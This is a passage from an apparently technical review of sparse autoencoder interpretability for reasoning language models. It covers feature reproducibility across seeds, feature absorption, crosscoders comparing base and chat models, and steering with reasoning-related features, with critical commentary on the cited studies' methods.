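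Some of these unmatched features are easy to label. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. The feature it was paired with in the second dictionary had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and an unrelated label. A good label is therefore weak evidence that a feature will reappear in another dictionary, and any single dictionary probably lacks many readable features.

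The share also depends on the training setup. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with larger dictionaries and with more active features, and more overlap with longer training. They also found ReLU dictionaries more reproducible than TopK ones. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, note that Song and colleagues found the opposite. They add that different numbers of dead features may explain part of the disagreement. The share also depends on which features a study counts. For example, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) leaves out features whose encoder and decoder directions barely align.

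Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the seed, and recorded how often each feature of one dictionary reappeared in the other 95. The average was about 75%. This is much higher than 42%, but the dictionaries were half as large and described the residual stream instead of an MLP, and their features only had to match on decoder directions. Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none.

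The table compares several designs on the same layer, all with 16,384 features. "Stable" features reappeared in at least 95% of runs and "unstable" ones in at most 5%.

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
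| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The ReLU dictionary was the most reproducible but left the most variance unexplained. JumpReLU matched the best TopK reconstruction with a third as many unstable features, though it needed more active features. Longer training reduced instability only up to a point, and in the main TopK setting about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

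Unstable features also had less effect on the model. They were active less than half as often as stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's next-token predictions. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the labels for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones. These results are reassuring for general claims about a dictionary, but less so for a claim about one feature at one token, because they are again averages over ordinary text.

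Reproducibility also distinguishes trained models from random ones, which label scores did not do in Heap and colleagues' tests. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply. A researcher who believes that feature 4395 represents doubt can use the same check by training a second dictionary from a new seed and looking for the same direction.

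### Attempts to make dictionaries agree

The best-known proposed remedy is the archetypal SAE, which Fel, Lubana and colleagues developed for image models in *Archetypal SAE* (2025). It must build each feature's direction as a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that sum to 1, whereas an ordinary SAE can place the direction anywhere. Using every activation would take too much computation, so the method groups them into clusters with k-means and averages the cluster centres instead. A relaxed version lets each direction move a small distance from its average.

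Fel and colleagues measured stability as the average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching. On the image model DINOv2, the relaxed version scored 0.927 and an ordinary TopK SAE scored 0.542, though they explained almost the same share of the variance (89.3% and 89.5%).

Brzozowski and Chung argue that most of this advantage comes from the starting point. In the published implementation, every run starts with its directions at the same cluster centres, so any two runs have identical decoders before training begins. The ordinary SAEs they are compared with start from different random directions.

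To separate the effect of the archetypal constraint from that of the shared starting directions, they started an ordinary TopK SAE from the same cluster centres, without the constraint. They measured the distance between runs as 1 minus the average matched cosine similarity, so lower is more stable. On DINOv2, the distance was 0.433 for ordinary SAEs with random starts, 0.243 for archetypal SAEs and 0.068 for ordinary SAEs with the shared start. The order was the same on Pythia-160M (0.200, 0.170 and 0.112). The constraint was therefore not needed for runs to agree, and it appeared to make them agree less.

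They then trained both designs from random starts on Pythia-160M. After 50 million tokens, the distance between nearest neighbours had fallen to about 0.17 for the ordinary SAEs but only to 0.35 for the archetypal ones. Brzozowski and Chung use "stabilization" to mean this movement from different starts towards a common solution, and argue that only stabilization is evidence that the data determine the features. Their experiments are small (one class of images, one language-model layer and no search over settings), so archetypal SAEs may do better elsewhere. But the original results don't show that the constraint makes independent runs converge.

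They also found that the measure is misleading when the average activation is far from zero, because all the cluster centres then point in roughly the same direction, whatever they represent. On Pythia-160M, the average cosine similarity between different centres was 0.362. After they subtracted the mean activation, it fell to 0.002.

Starting two dictionaries from the same point can be a useful convention because it makes them easier to compare, but the resulting matches aren't evidence that the features are real. The same problem affects comparisons between layers. Balagansky and colleagues matched features across adjacent layers of Gemma 2 using Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. Paulo and Belrose later learned from DeepMind that every SAE in the collection had started from the same random seed, and they think the good matches probably depend on this.

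To address instability more directly, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several independently trained dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable features. This method requires training several dictionaries to get one. It also favors features that many runs find, which is sensible for a reference dictionary but could discard a rare feature that matters to one stage of reasoning.

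### Larger dictionaries and the search for basic units

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a small dictionary is simply a shorter version of a large one. If it were, researchers could choose a large enough dictionary and stop worrying about size. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members cannot be divided into smaller meaningful parts).

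They tested completeness by adding features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2. Adding a feature with no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary usually improved reconstruction, so the feature carried information the smaller dictionary had missed. Adding a feature with a close counterpart usually made reconstruction worse, because the dictionary now represented the same thing twice. In a dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest features in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3.

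Larger dictionaries also split a smaller dictionary's broad features into several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Gemma-2-2B, where one feature is active on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". This does little harm if the researcher knows about both features, but counting only one would miss part of the concept.

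Features can also merge. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with six features can describe a blue square as "blue" plus "square", with two features active. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, so only one needs to be active. The sparsity penalty favours the second description, although "blue square" is hardly more basic than "blue" or "square".

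Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It represented each of 49,152 features using about four of 2,304 more general ones. For example, a feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

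The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the meta-SAE is also designed to favor sparse descriptions. The experiment therefore shows that the directions share meaningful parts, but not that these parts are the true basic units. Leask and colleagues do not claim that they are, and advise trying several dictionary sizes for each task. A study of reasoning might therefore find that one feature drives the doubt stage when it uses one dictionary, and that five features drive it when it uses a larger one, even though the model is the same.

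### Absorption: when the right feature stays silent

Splitting and merging complicate comparisons between dictionaries. Absorption can mislead even someone who uses a single dictionary, because a feature with a fixed index and an accurate-looking label stays inactive in some cases where it should activate.

Feature absorption can occur when one property implies another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" along (1, 0) and "short" along (0, 1), so its activation at the word "short" is (1, 1). A dictionary with one feature for each property needs both at strength 1, for a total strength of 2. If the second feature's direction is (0.71, 0.71) instead, that feature alone reconstructs the activation equally well at strength 1.41. Because the sparsity penalty increases with total strength, training builds the "starts with S" direction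 into the "short" feature and switches off the general feature for that word.

Chanin and colleagues found this pattern in a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Feature 6510 seemed to detect tokens that start with S and was active on most of them, but not on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", was active there instead. To locate the information about the first letter, they trained a linear probe (a simple classifier on the dense activation) to recognise tokens that start with S. Feature 1085's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But feature 1085 was active about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation.

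They then asked the model for the first letter of "short" and switched off individual features. Switching off feature 1085, the "short" feature, had by far the largest effect on the answer. The effect disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from feature 1085 before repeating the test. The "short" feature therefore carried the information about the first letter.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates absorption. It counts a case only if the main features don't activate at all and one other feature clearly dominates, and it doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where the model has already moved the letter information to a later token.

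These tests concern only spelling, but the same problem could seriously distort the analysis of a reasoning trace. If a dictionary has a general feature for doubt and a narrower one for doubt about arithmetic, the general one may not activate on steps that express doubt about a calculation. A researcher who counts its activations would conclude that those steps contain no doubt. Zero activity is therefore weaker evidence of absence than it seems, and it helps to check the same steps with a probe.

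### One index for two models

Researchers often want to know what a model gained from further training, for example when a company turns a base model into a chat or reasoning model. Two separate dictionaries are a poor tool for this, because many of their differences would come from the seeds. A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by training one dictionary on both models at once. (Other versions cover several layers of a single model in the same way.)

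Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, studied a crosscoder that reads the activations of a base model and its chat version on the same text. Each feature has one strength fᵢ, shared by both models, and two directions, pᵢ in the base model and qᵢ in the chat model.

base activation ≈ b + f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + …

chat activation ≈ c + f₁q₁ + f₂q₂ + …

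Here b and c are constant offsets. Feature 4395 now refers to the same entry in both models, though only within this crosscoder. Training another crosscoder from a new seed would change the feature numbers again.

If pᵢ has shrunk to zero while qᵢ has not, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model. Earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues, who introduced crosscoders, used this sign to find what chat training had added. Minder and colleagues show that the original sparsity penalty can produce it by mistake. For each feature, the penalty is

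λ fᵢ (‖pᵢ‖ + ‖qᵢ‖)

Suppose a feature of strength 1 contributes a vector of length 1 to the chat activation and one of length 0.1 to the base activation. With λ = 0.4, keeping the base direction at its true length adds 0.04 to the loss, while dropping it adds a squared error of 0.01. Training therefore removes the base direction, and a concept that is merely weaker in the base model looks absent from it.

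The second problem arises because two exclusive features can have the same total penalty as one shared feature. This happens when one has only the direction pᵢ, the other has only qᵢ, and both are active at the same strength on the same tokens. The crosscoder can then list the concept twice, once as exclusive to the base model and once as exclusive to the chat model. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with directions whose cosine similarity was 1.

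To detect both errors, they took the direction of each supposedly chat-only feature and measured how much of it was present in the base model's activations compared with the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. They applied this test to crosscoders for the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B. With the original penalty, the crosscoder had 3,176 apparently chat-only features, many of which failed the test.

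A BatchTopK crosscoder mostly avoided both problems because it has no penalty that shrinks directions, and because representing one concept with two features takes up two of the limited slots for active features. It produced fewer chat-only features, but more of them passed the test, including features for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal. Minder and colleagues recommend BatchTopK for such comparisons. Their warning also applies to claims that a feature is new in a reasoning model, such as those arising from Galichin and colleagues' comparison of a base model with a reasoning model.

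### What is reproducible on the dense side

Dense activations are computed without a dictionary, so training a dictionary with a new seed doesn't change them. For a fixed model and text, each coordinate has the same value every time, apart from rounding. But the coordinates of two separately trained models need not correspond, because the whole space can be rotated. Interpreting an activation also requires choosing directions or subspaces within it, and some of these are more reproducible than others.

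Separately trained dictionaries can recover the same subspace even when their individual features differ. If a model uses a plane of activation space in many different ways, two dictionaries can divide that plane into different sets of directions and both reconstruct it well. Gerasimov and colleagues created this situation artificially, with 80 features spread over a 32-dimensional space and another 20 confined to a plane. Nearly every run recovered the 80, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

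Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of the same thing in GPT-2. The main dimensions spanned by one run's unstable features described another run's unstable features almost as well as that other run's own dimensions did. But the unstable features effectively occupied 59–65% of the 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500. Even a random subspace of 450 dimensions would capture about 59% of the squared length of a typical direction, so some agreement would occur even if the two runs' subspaces were unrelated. The result supports the idea that different runs divide up a common region in different ways, but Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that this explains every unstable feature. A researcher can examine the shared region, though it is much harder to name than a single feature.

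Probe directions are reproducible when the labelled activations stay the same. Paulo and Belrose attribute the SAE's dependence on the seed to the many local optima in its loss. A standard logistic-regression probe with a penalty on the squared size of its weights has exactly one best solution, so every run should reach the same direction. A direction can also be computed as the difference between the average activation in doubt steps and in other steps, which involves no random choice.

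But this agreement comes from the procedure, much as it does for two SAEs with the same initialization. With a few hundred labelled steps in a 4,096-dimensional space, many directions separate the examples perfectly, and the penalty selects one of them. Other traces, or another person's labels for the stages, could produce a different direction. A fairer test would train two probes on separate sets of traces and compare their directions, as Gerasimov and colleagues compare features across seeds.

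## Finding the features active at each stage of reasoning

Feature dictionaries are trained without information about stages of reasoning, so researchers have to match features to stages afterwards. The simplest way is to pick words that mark a stage and look for features that are active near them. Researchers can also represent each sentence or step as a single vector and train the dictionary on those vectors, so that a feature describes a whole step instead of a token.

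### Scoring features by the words around them

Galichin and colleagues looked for reasoning features by starting from words. Their dictionary of 65,536 features describes layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, about 60% of the way through the model. They trained it on a billion tokens, half from chat conversations and half from reasoning traces that the much larger DeepSeek-R1 generated.

To choose the words, they compared DeepSeek-R1's traces with reference solutions to the same problems and ranked words by how much more often they occur in the traces. They dropped most words that are also common in books and picked ten of the rest by hand: "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another". The last two count only with a capital letter, because in lowercase they usually don't mark a change of direction.

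The model's accuracy does seem to depend on these words. When Galichin and colleagues banned them from its reasoning, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, fell from 53.3% to 20.0%. Banning ten random words instead lowered it to 48.6% on average. On MATH-500, a set of 500 easier competition problems, the ban lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 86.6%, and random bans lowered it to 89.4%. But each word a model writes becomes input for the words that follow, so banning "wait" could cause wrong answers whether or not any feature in the dictionary represents doubt.

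They then scored every feature with a formula they call ReasonScore:

ReasonScoreᵢ = rᵢ × Hᵢ^α − oᵢ

Here rᵢ is feature i's share of the dictionary's total activity near the ten words, where "near" means from two tokens before the word to three tokens after it. Its share everywhere else is oᵢ. The subtraction removes features that are simply active all the time. Hᵢ measures how evenly the feature's activity is spread over the ten words:

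Hᵢ = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₁₀ log p₁₀) / log 10

where pⱼ is the feature's average strength near word j, divided by the sum of its averages for all ten words. This is an entropy, scaled to run from 0 (active near one word only) to 1 (equally active near all ten). The exponent α, set to 0.7, controls how much the spread matters.

Suppose a feature has 0.4% of the activity near the ten words and 0.1% elsewhere. If it is equally active near all ten, its score is 0.004 − 0.001 = 0.003. If it is equally active near only two of them, H is 0.30, the first term shrinks to 43%, and the score drops to about 0.0007. If it is active only near "wait", H is 0 and the score is −0.001, however well the feature tracks doubt. In the train problem, the model moves from computation to doubt at the word "Wait".

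The window also mixes causes with effects. It covers six positions around a one-token word, but only the two before the word can have helped produce it. A feature that merely responds to "Wait" can therefore also score well.

Galichin and colleagues calculated the scores on 10 million tokens of reasoning traces and kept the top 0.3% of features, or about 200. They chose this cut-off because people could check 200 features by hand, and the scores keep falling smoothly beyond it. Keeping the top 0.3% would return about 200 features from any dictionary of this size, even one with random directions, so the count doesn't measure how many reasoning features the model has.

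The subtraction in the formula is useful, as shown by a study that ranked features without it. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) ranked features by their total activity while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote its reasoning. The top feature, 4416, had almost the same strength on easy, medium and hard problems (75.2, 72.8 and 73.9). When they suppressed the three highest-ranked features one at a time, the model's formulas and boxed answers deteriorated. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reasoning and formatting share the same representations. It seems at least as likely that ranking by total activity picks out general-purpose features that are necessary for all mathematical text.

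They also report that activity is concentrated in a few features when the model reasons and spread across more features when it has to answer directly. However, they trained a separate dictionary for each mode, on different text and different numbers of tokens, so the difference could come from the dictionaries.

### From 200 candidates to 46

Galichin and colleagues inspected all 200 candidates by hand. They kept a feature if the relevant concept was reliably present when the feature was active, if it was active in various reasoning tasks, and if its effect on next-token scores made sense for reasoning. This left 46 features, which they sorted into uncertainty (such as feature 61104), exploration (25953) and reflection (4395 and 46691). They could not confidently classify the other candidates but say some of them may also contribute to reasoning.

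As a second check, the researchers strengthened or weakened each of the 46 features while the model wrote and asked GPT-4o to describe what had changed. Only five features fell into a mixed "other" group, but the descriptions often differ from the labels people had given. GPT-4o put the "uncertainty" feature 61104 in a group for conceptual depth and elaboration, the "exploration" feature 25953 under self-correction, and the "reflection" feature 46691 under handling of edge cases. People mostly looked at when a feature is active, while GPT-4o looked at how it changes the text. Still, counting active features to measure the uncertainty in a stage would give different results with the two sets of labels.

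### What happens when the features are strengthened

Strengthening a feature in this way is called steering. The experimenter adds the feature's direction to the activation at every token the model generates:

x′ = x + γ × fᵢᵐᵃˣ × dᵢ

where fᵢᵐᵃˣ is the highest strength the feature reaches in a sample of traces and γ sets the size of the push. Galichin and colleagues used γ = 2. They first tried all 46 features on MATH-500, where nine improved accuracy by at least half a percentage point, 29 made little difference and eight lowered it by up to four points. They then took the nine best features, along with feature 3942, which makes the model write less, and tested them more widely. This table gives the results they report for seven of the ten. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions, and trace lengths are in thousands of tokens.

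| Steered feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Length, AIME | Length, MATH-500 | Length, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 12.4 | 3.9 | 7.9 |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | 11.1 | 3.4 | 6.7 |
| 4395 | 56.7% | 95.4% | 52.0% | 14.7 | 4.1 | 8.5 |
| 16441 | 60.0% | 95.0% | 54.0% | 14.0 | 4.1 | 8.3 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 14.1 | 4.7 | 9.0 |
| 25953 | 60.0% | 94.2% | 53.0% | 12.8 | 4.2 | 8.1 |
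| 46691 | 56.7% | 94.2% | 54.0% | 14.0 | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| 61104 | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 12.0 | 3.6 | 7.5 |

For six of the seven features, the steered model did better than the unsteered model on all three tests. I would not dismiss that as luck if the comparison were clean.

The gains are small, though. The largest gain on AIME, from 53.3% to 66.7%, is four more problems solved out of 30, and four of the other features each raised the score by one problem. If we treat the 30 problems as a sample, a score of 53.3% has a standard error of about nine points. Feature 61104 is also the best of the ten they tried. They chose the features on the same MATH-500 problems they later tested on, so those results are not an independent test.

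The baseline may also be too low. The unsteered scores and trace lengths are identical to those in the word-ban experiment, which reports the accuracy of single answers, while the steering results are majority votes over four answers. Voting usually raises accuracy, so if the unsteered scores are for single answers, part of every gain comes from the voting. The results also include no comparison with steering by the same amount in a random direction, so they don't show that the gains depend on these particular directions.

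Galichin and colleagues say that strengthening certain features lengthens the model's reasoning and is associated with better performance. The headline figures for MATH-500, 2.2 points more accuracy and 20.5% longer traces, come from two different features (4395 and 16778). Feature 61104 has the best AIME score but shortened the traces on all three tests, which is odd for a feature labelled "uncertainty".

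Longer traces don't always contain more useful work, either. When asked how many r's are in "strawberry", the unsteered model spelled out the word, counted once and answered three. The steered model recounted the letters several times, wavering between two and three, before giving the same answer. Steering clearly changed the model's writing, but there is no sign in this example that it changed the quality of the reasoning.

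### Whether reasoning training creates the features

Galichin and colleagues also claim that the features are present only in models with reasoning capabilities. To test this, they trained an SAE on the activations of the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on ordinary web text. They then continued training it in two rounds, changing the model in one and the text in the other. They counted each of the original 46 features as present if its cosine similarity to any direction in the new dictionary was at least 0.7.

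| Model | Text | Features present |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Web text | 0% |
| Base | Reasoning traces | 4% |
| Reasoning | Web text | 0% |
| Reasoning | Reasoning traces (text switched first) | 60% |
| Reasoning | Reasoning traces (model switched first) | 51% |

The test found none of these features when the reasoning model processed web text, even though that model must have them if any model does. A dictionary is unlikely to learn a direction that is rarely active on its training text, so the base model's 0% on web text is almost no evidence about whether it has the features. The useful comparison is between the two models on reasoning traces, where the figures are 4% for the base model and 51–60% for the reasoning model.

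This large gap has another possible explanation. The 46 features came from a dictionary trained on the reasoning model and largely on reasoning traces. The final dictionaries were trained under similar conditions, so any feature of the original should be more likely to reappear in them, even one unrelated to reasoning, such as a feature for commas. They also had one more round of training than the dictionary with 4%. A control group of ordinary features would show how much of the gap is specific to reasoning. Galichin and colleagues used such a control when they looked for the features in other layers. In layer 15, they found close matches for 39.5% of the 200 candidates and 24.0% of random features. They report no such control for the two models.

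The test also missed at least 40% of the 46 features that should be there, even with the reasoning model and reasoning traces. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to continuing an old SAE's training instead of training a new one. They also note that fine-tuning could rotate a feature's direction enough to push it below the threshold.

Work on the same pair of models suggests that the base model already contains some of the representations used in reasoning. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a direction in the activations of the base Llama-3.1-8B that makes the reasoning model backtrack when added to its activations. Adding the same direction to the base model's activations does not cause backtracking. The direction therefore existed before the reasoning training, which changed its effect on later computation.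 A dictionary describes which directions a model's activations contain at one layer, so it could easily miss such a change.

These results support the claim that, when both models read reasoning traces, an SAE finds directions like these much more readily in the reasoning model than in the base model. They do not establish that the directions are "present only in reasoning models", because the base model may have them in a weaker or rotated form.

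### One vector per sentence

Starting from ten words limits the search to the stages those words mark. In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary on whole steps without choosing any words or behaviours beforehand. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B 500 mathematics problems and split its traces into steps at line breaks. They then ran each trace through the model again and used the activation at each step's line-break token to represent the whole step.

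Attention can gather information about a whole step into the activation at its last token, which the model also uses to choose the first token of the next step. This activation can therefore carry information about both what the model has just written and what it will write next.

The dictionary has only 2,048 features, because Zhang and colleagues expected reasoning behaviours to be much less varied than language. After training the dictionary, they asked GPT-5 to label each step as reflection (checking earlier work), backtracking (switching to a new approach) or other, and looked up which features were most active in each group. The reflection features formed a fairly tight cluster, as did the backtracking features, and the two clusters overlapped. The features for other steps were scattered.

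The SAE learned without labels, but people chose the behaviour categories and GPT-5 applied them. The labels closely follow the wording of the steps. Zhang and colleagues found that a simple keyword list, with "wait" and "make sure" for reflection and "alternatively" and "another way" for backtracking, agreed on more than 85% of steps with each language model they tried as a judge. They take this as a sign that the labels are reliable, but it also means the clusters could reflect typical opening phrases as much as types of reasoning.

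To see what the features do, they averaged the directions of features specific to reflection into one vector w of length 1. They then removed or amplified this vector's share of the activation h at the end of each step:

removed: h′ = h − w(w·h)

amplified: h′ = h + w(w·h)

On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the unmodified model wrote an average of 90.5 reflection steps. Removing the component lowered the average to 73.6, and amplifying it raised the average to 131.0. Changes 1.5 times as large produced averages of 58.6 and 166.9. The paper's general formula has the opposite sign, but its worked example matches the version given here. The same vector also changed the amount of reflection on science and logic questions, although the dictionary was trained only on mathematics.

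The steady response to larger changes is good evidence that the direction affects how often the model reflects. But removing the component completely left about four-fifths of the reflection steps in place, so most reflection does not depend on this direction at this point in the model.

Zhang and colleagues made these changes after the model's last layer, where little more than the final matrix lies between the activation and the scores for the next token. No later layer or token uses the modified activation, so the intervention can change the opening word of the next step and affects later text only through that word. The result shows that a direction in the last layer can make a step more likely to open with a word such as "Wait", but it doesn't reveal the earlier computation that leads the model to check its work.

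They also looked for features connected with confidence. Because confidence is hard to define by a list of words, they searched for the combination of features that would make the model's next-token predictions most certain, and called the result a confidence vector. Steering with it cut reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy fell from 23.33% to 20.00%, a difference of one problem out of 30. That is too few problems to show whether the lost steps were useless or the model was too weak for them to matter. The search found something that no word list would have provided, but the researchers still had to choose certainty as its target.

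### Smaller dictionaries and what they recover

Zhang and colleagues also prove that if the activations are sparse sums of nearly perpendicular directions, with limited noise, then with enough data every local optimum of SAE training recovers those directions, up to their order and length. They can't observe the true directions, so they check the assumptions on the directions their SAE found. An SAE is designed to produce sparse codes, so this check can't establish that the model's own activations have the required form. Large token-level dictionaries also differ considerably between seeds, which they should not do if the assumptions held for them.

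Much smaller dictionaries come closer to this ideal. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) represented each sentence by the average of its token activations and trained dictionaries of 5 to 50 features. They assumed that a sentence usually serves one to three functions, so they allowed only a few active features per sentence. A language model then named each feature after reading 100 of the sentences that activated it most and 100 random ones from the same group.

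When a 15-feature dictionary was retrained with five different seeds, on average 93.3% of the features in one run had a counterpart in another, using one-to-one matching and the usual threshold of 0.7. The share was 30–42% for the large dictionaries of Paulo and Belrose. But a dictionary with only 15 features captures less detail. It can have a feature for checking a result but can't distinguish doubt about a unit conversion from doubt about a sum. An average over a sentence includes its last words, so it describes the finished sentence and doesn't show what started it.

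Venhoff and colleagues then used these features to study what reasoning training adds to a base model. The base model generated the solution while the reasoning model processed the same text. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the researchers used the SAE to identify the kind of reasoning step most active in the reasoning model, then added a matching dense vector to the base model's activation. They trained these vectors separately instead of using the SAE's own directions, because an SAE finds directions that explain variance, which may not be the ones that cause behaviour.

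The results depended on how the reasoning model was trained. For four models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own correct answers, the combination closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models, although it changed only 5–12% of the tokens. The choice of category mattered, since choosing categories at random reduced the share of the gap closed from about 77% to 20–28% in the two pairs tested. For four others trained by distillation, which means imitating a stronger model's traces, the combination closed an average of only 11% of the gap.

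DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, which Galichin and colleagues studied, is one of the distilled models. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, its base model scored 45.6% alone and 44.0% with the added vectors, while the reasoning model scored 94.3%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that distillation installs new mechanisms, whereas reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has. They acknowledge that their method of finding vectors might work less well for distilled models.

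This is compatible with the findings of Ward and colleagues because the base Llama model can contain a direction related to backtracking and still lack the later computation that turns it into backtracking. In that case, adding vectors to the base model would achieve little. This also supports Galichin and colleagues' view that this particular model gained something new from its training, but it does not support extending that view to reasoning models in general.

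### Encoding only what a step adds

The step-level SAE of Yang and colleagues is meant to leave out the background that an activation carries over from the problem and earlier steps. In the last step of the train problem, the model adds 2 hours 30 minutes to 9:40. Both numbers are already in the text, so a description of the step's contribution only needs to record that the model adds them and gives the answer.

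Their encoder is a whole language model, not a single matrix. It reads the context (the question and the earlier steps), a separator and the finished step, and its last activation is a dense vector h. One further layer turns h into the sparse code:

f = ReLU(W h + b)

The decoder is another language model that receives the context and the code f and has to write out the step word for word. Because it can read the context, the code only needs to supply what the context doesn't determine. Yang and colleagues started both encoder and decoder from Qwen2.5-0.5B in one version and from Llama-3.2-1B in another, then trained them on hundreds of thousands of worked solutions.

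The training loss is the decoder's average negative log-probability for the correct tokens plus λ times the sum of the feature strengths. An automatic controller raises λ when that sum is above a target of 10 and lowers it when the sum is below. Training also adds a little random noise to every feature, since otherwise the encoder could store a lot of information in the later decimal places of a few numbers. Together, the noise and the limit on the sum form an information bottleneck, which restricts how much the code can carry and makes it wasteful to repeat the context.

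To check that the code of a step leaves out the problem's background, Yang and colleagues decoded it in the context of a different problem and asked language models whether the result repeated the original background. Scores averaged between 4.91 and 4.99 out of 5, where 5 means no repetition. This is good evidence that little background reaches the decoded text, but not that the code captures the step, because the judges had instructions to give even incoherent text a high score if it repeated nothing.

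The codes are much less sparse than those of a typical dictionary. They have as many features as the dense vector has numbers, and on average 29% of the features are active in the Qwen version and 16% in the Llama version, compared with 0.13% in Galichin and colleagues' dictionary. Greater sparsity did not make the features easier to describe. Yang and colleagues used an automatic method to find text patterns that predict when each feature is active. On GSM8K, the patterns scored 79.5 out of 100 with a sparsity target of 10, but 52.7 with a stricter target of 3. Yang and colleagues suggest that the stricter target forces several concepts into one feature.

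### Sparse codes against the dense vectors they come from

Yang and colleagues directly compare a sparse code with the dense vector behind it, which is rare. They trained the same kind of probe, a three-layer network, on each to predict properties of a step, including whether it is correct, whether it follows logically from the context, how many tokens it has, and its first token. They also tested an ordinary token-level SAE, using either the last token's features or a learned summary of all the tokens in the step. The baseline always predicts the most common or average answer.

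| Input to the probe | Correct, GSM8K | Correct, MATH-500 | Logical, MATH-500 | Length error, GSM8K | First-token perplexity, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70.49% | 70.65% | 55.06% | 28.04 | 61.01 |
| Token SAE, last token | 72.44% | 86.79% | 60.56% | 29.06 | 103.54 |
| Token SAE, summary | 74.38% | 86.88% | 67.43% | 25.79 | 61.55 |
| Qwen, dense vector | 72.30% | 74.52% | 70.35% | 22.71 | 16.75 |
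| Qwen, sparse code | 78.58% | 82.74% | 76.56% | 2.10 | 4.09 |
| Llama, dense vector | 73.42% | 79.11% | 63.35% | 20.55 | 19.00 |
| Llama, sparse code | 80.55% | 86.24% | 71.91% | 2.02 | 2.66 |

(Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the probe is choosing between, so lower is better.)

Each sparse code does better than its dense vector on every measure. On GSM8K, the sparse codes are eight to ten points better than always guessing "correct", compared with only two to three points for the dense vectors. The token-level SAE does poorly on length and on GSM8K, but it has the best score for correctness on MATH-500, so step-level features are not always better.

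The sparse code can't contain more information than the dense vector, however, because it is calculated from that vector alone. If a probe g predicts the length of a step from the sparse code f with an error of 2.10, then g(ReLU(W h + b)) predicts it from the dense vector h with the same error. The dense vector therefore contained the information needed to predict the length that accurately, but the probe with an error of 22.71 failed to extract it. A probe on the sparse code in effect has one more layer, which was already trained on a large number of solutions as part of the SAE.

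The comparison shows that this trained layer makes the information easier to use, which is a practical advantage, but it does not show that sparsity is the reason. Testing that would require a second code from an encoder, layer and decoder trained in the same way but without the sparsity penalty, and Yang and colleagues do not include one.

The labelling may also give the sparse code an advantage. Yang and colleagues decoded each sparse code into text and labelled that text instead of the original step. The probe on the sparse code therefore predicts properties of text decoded from that same code, which may partly explain its high accuracy on length and first token.

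### Whether the model knew beforehand

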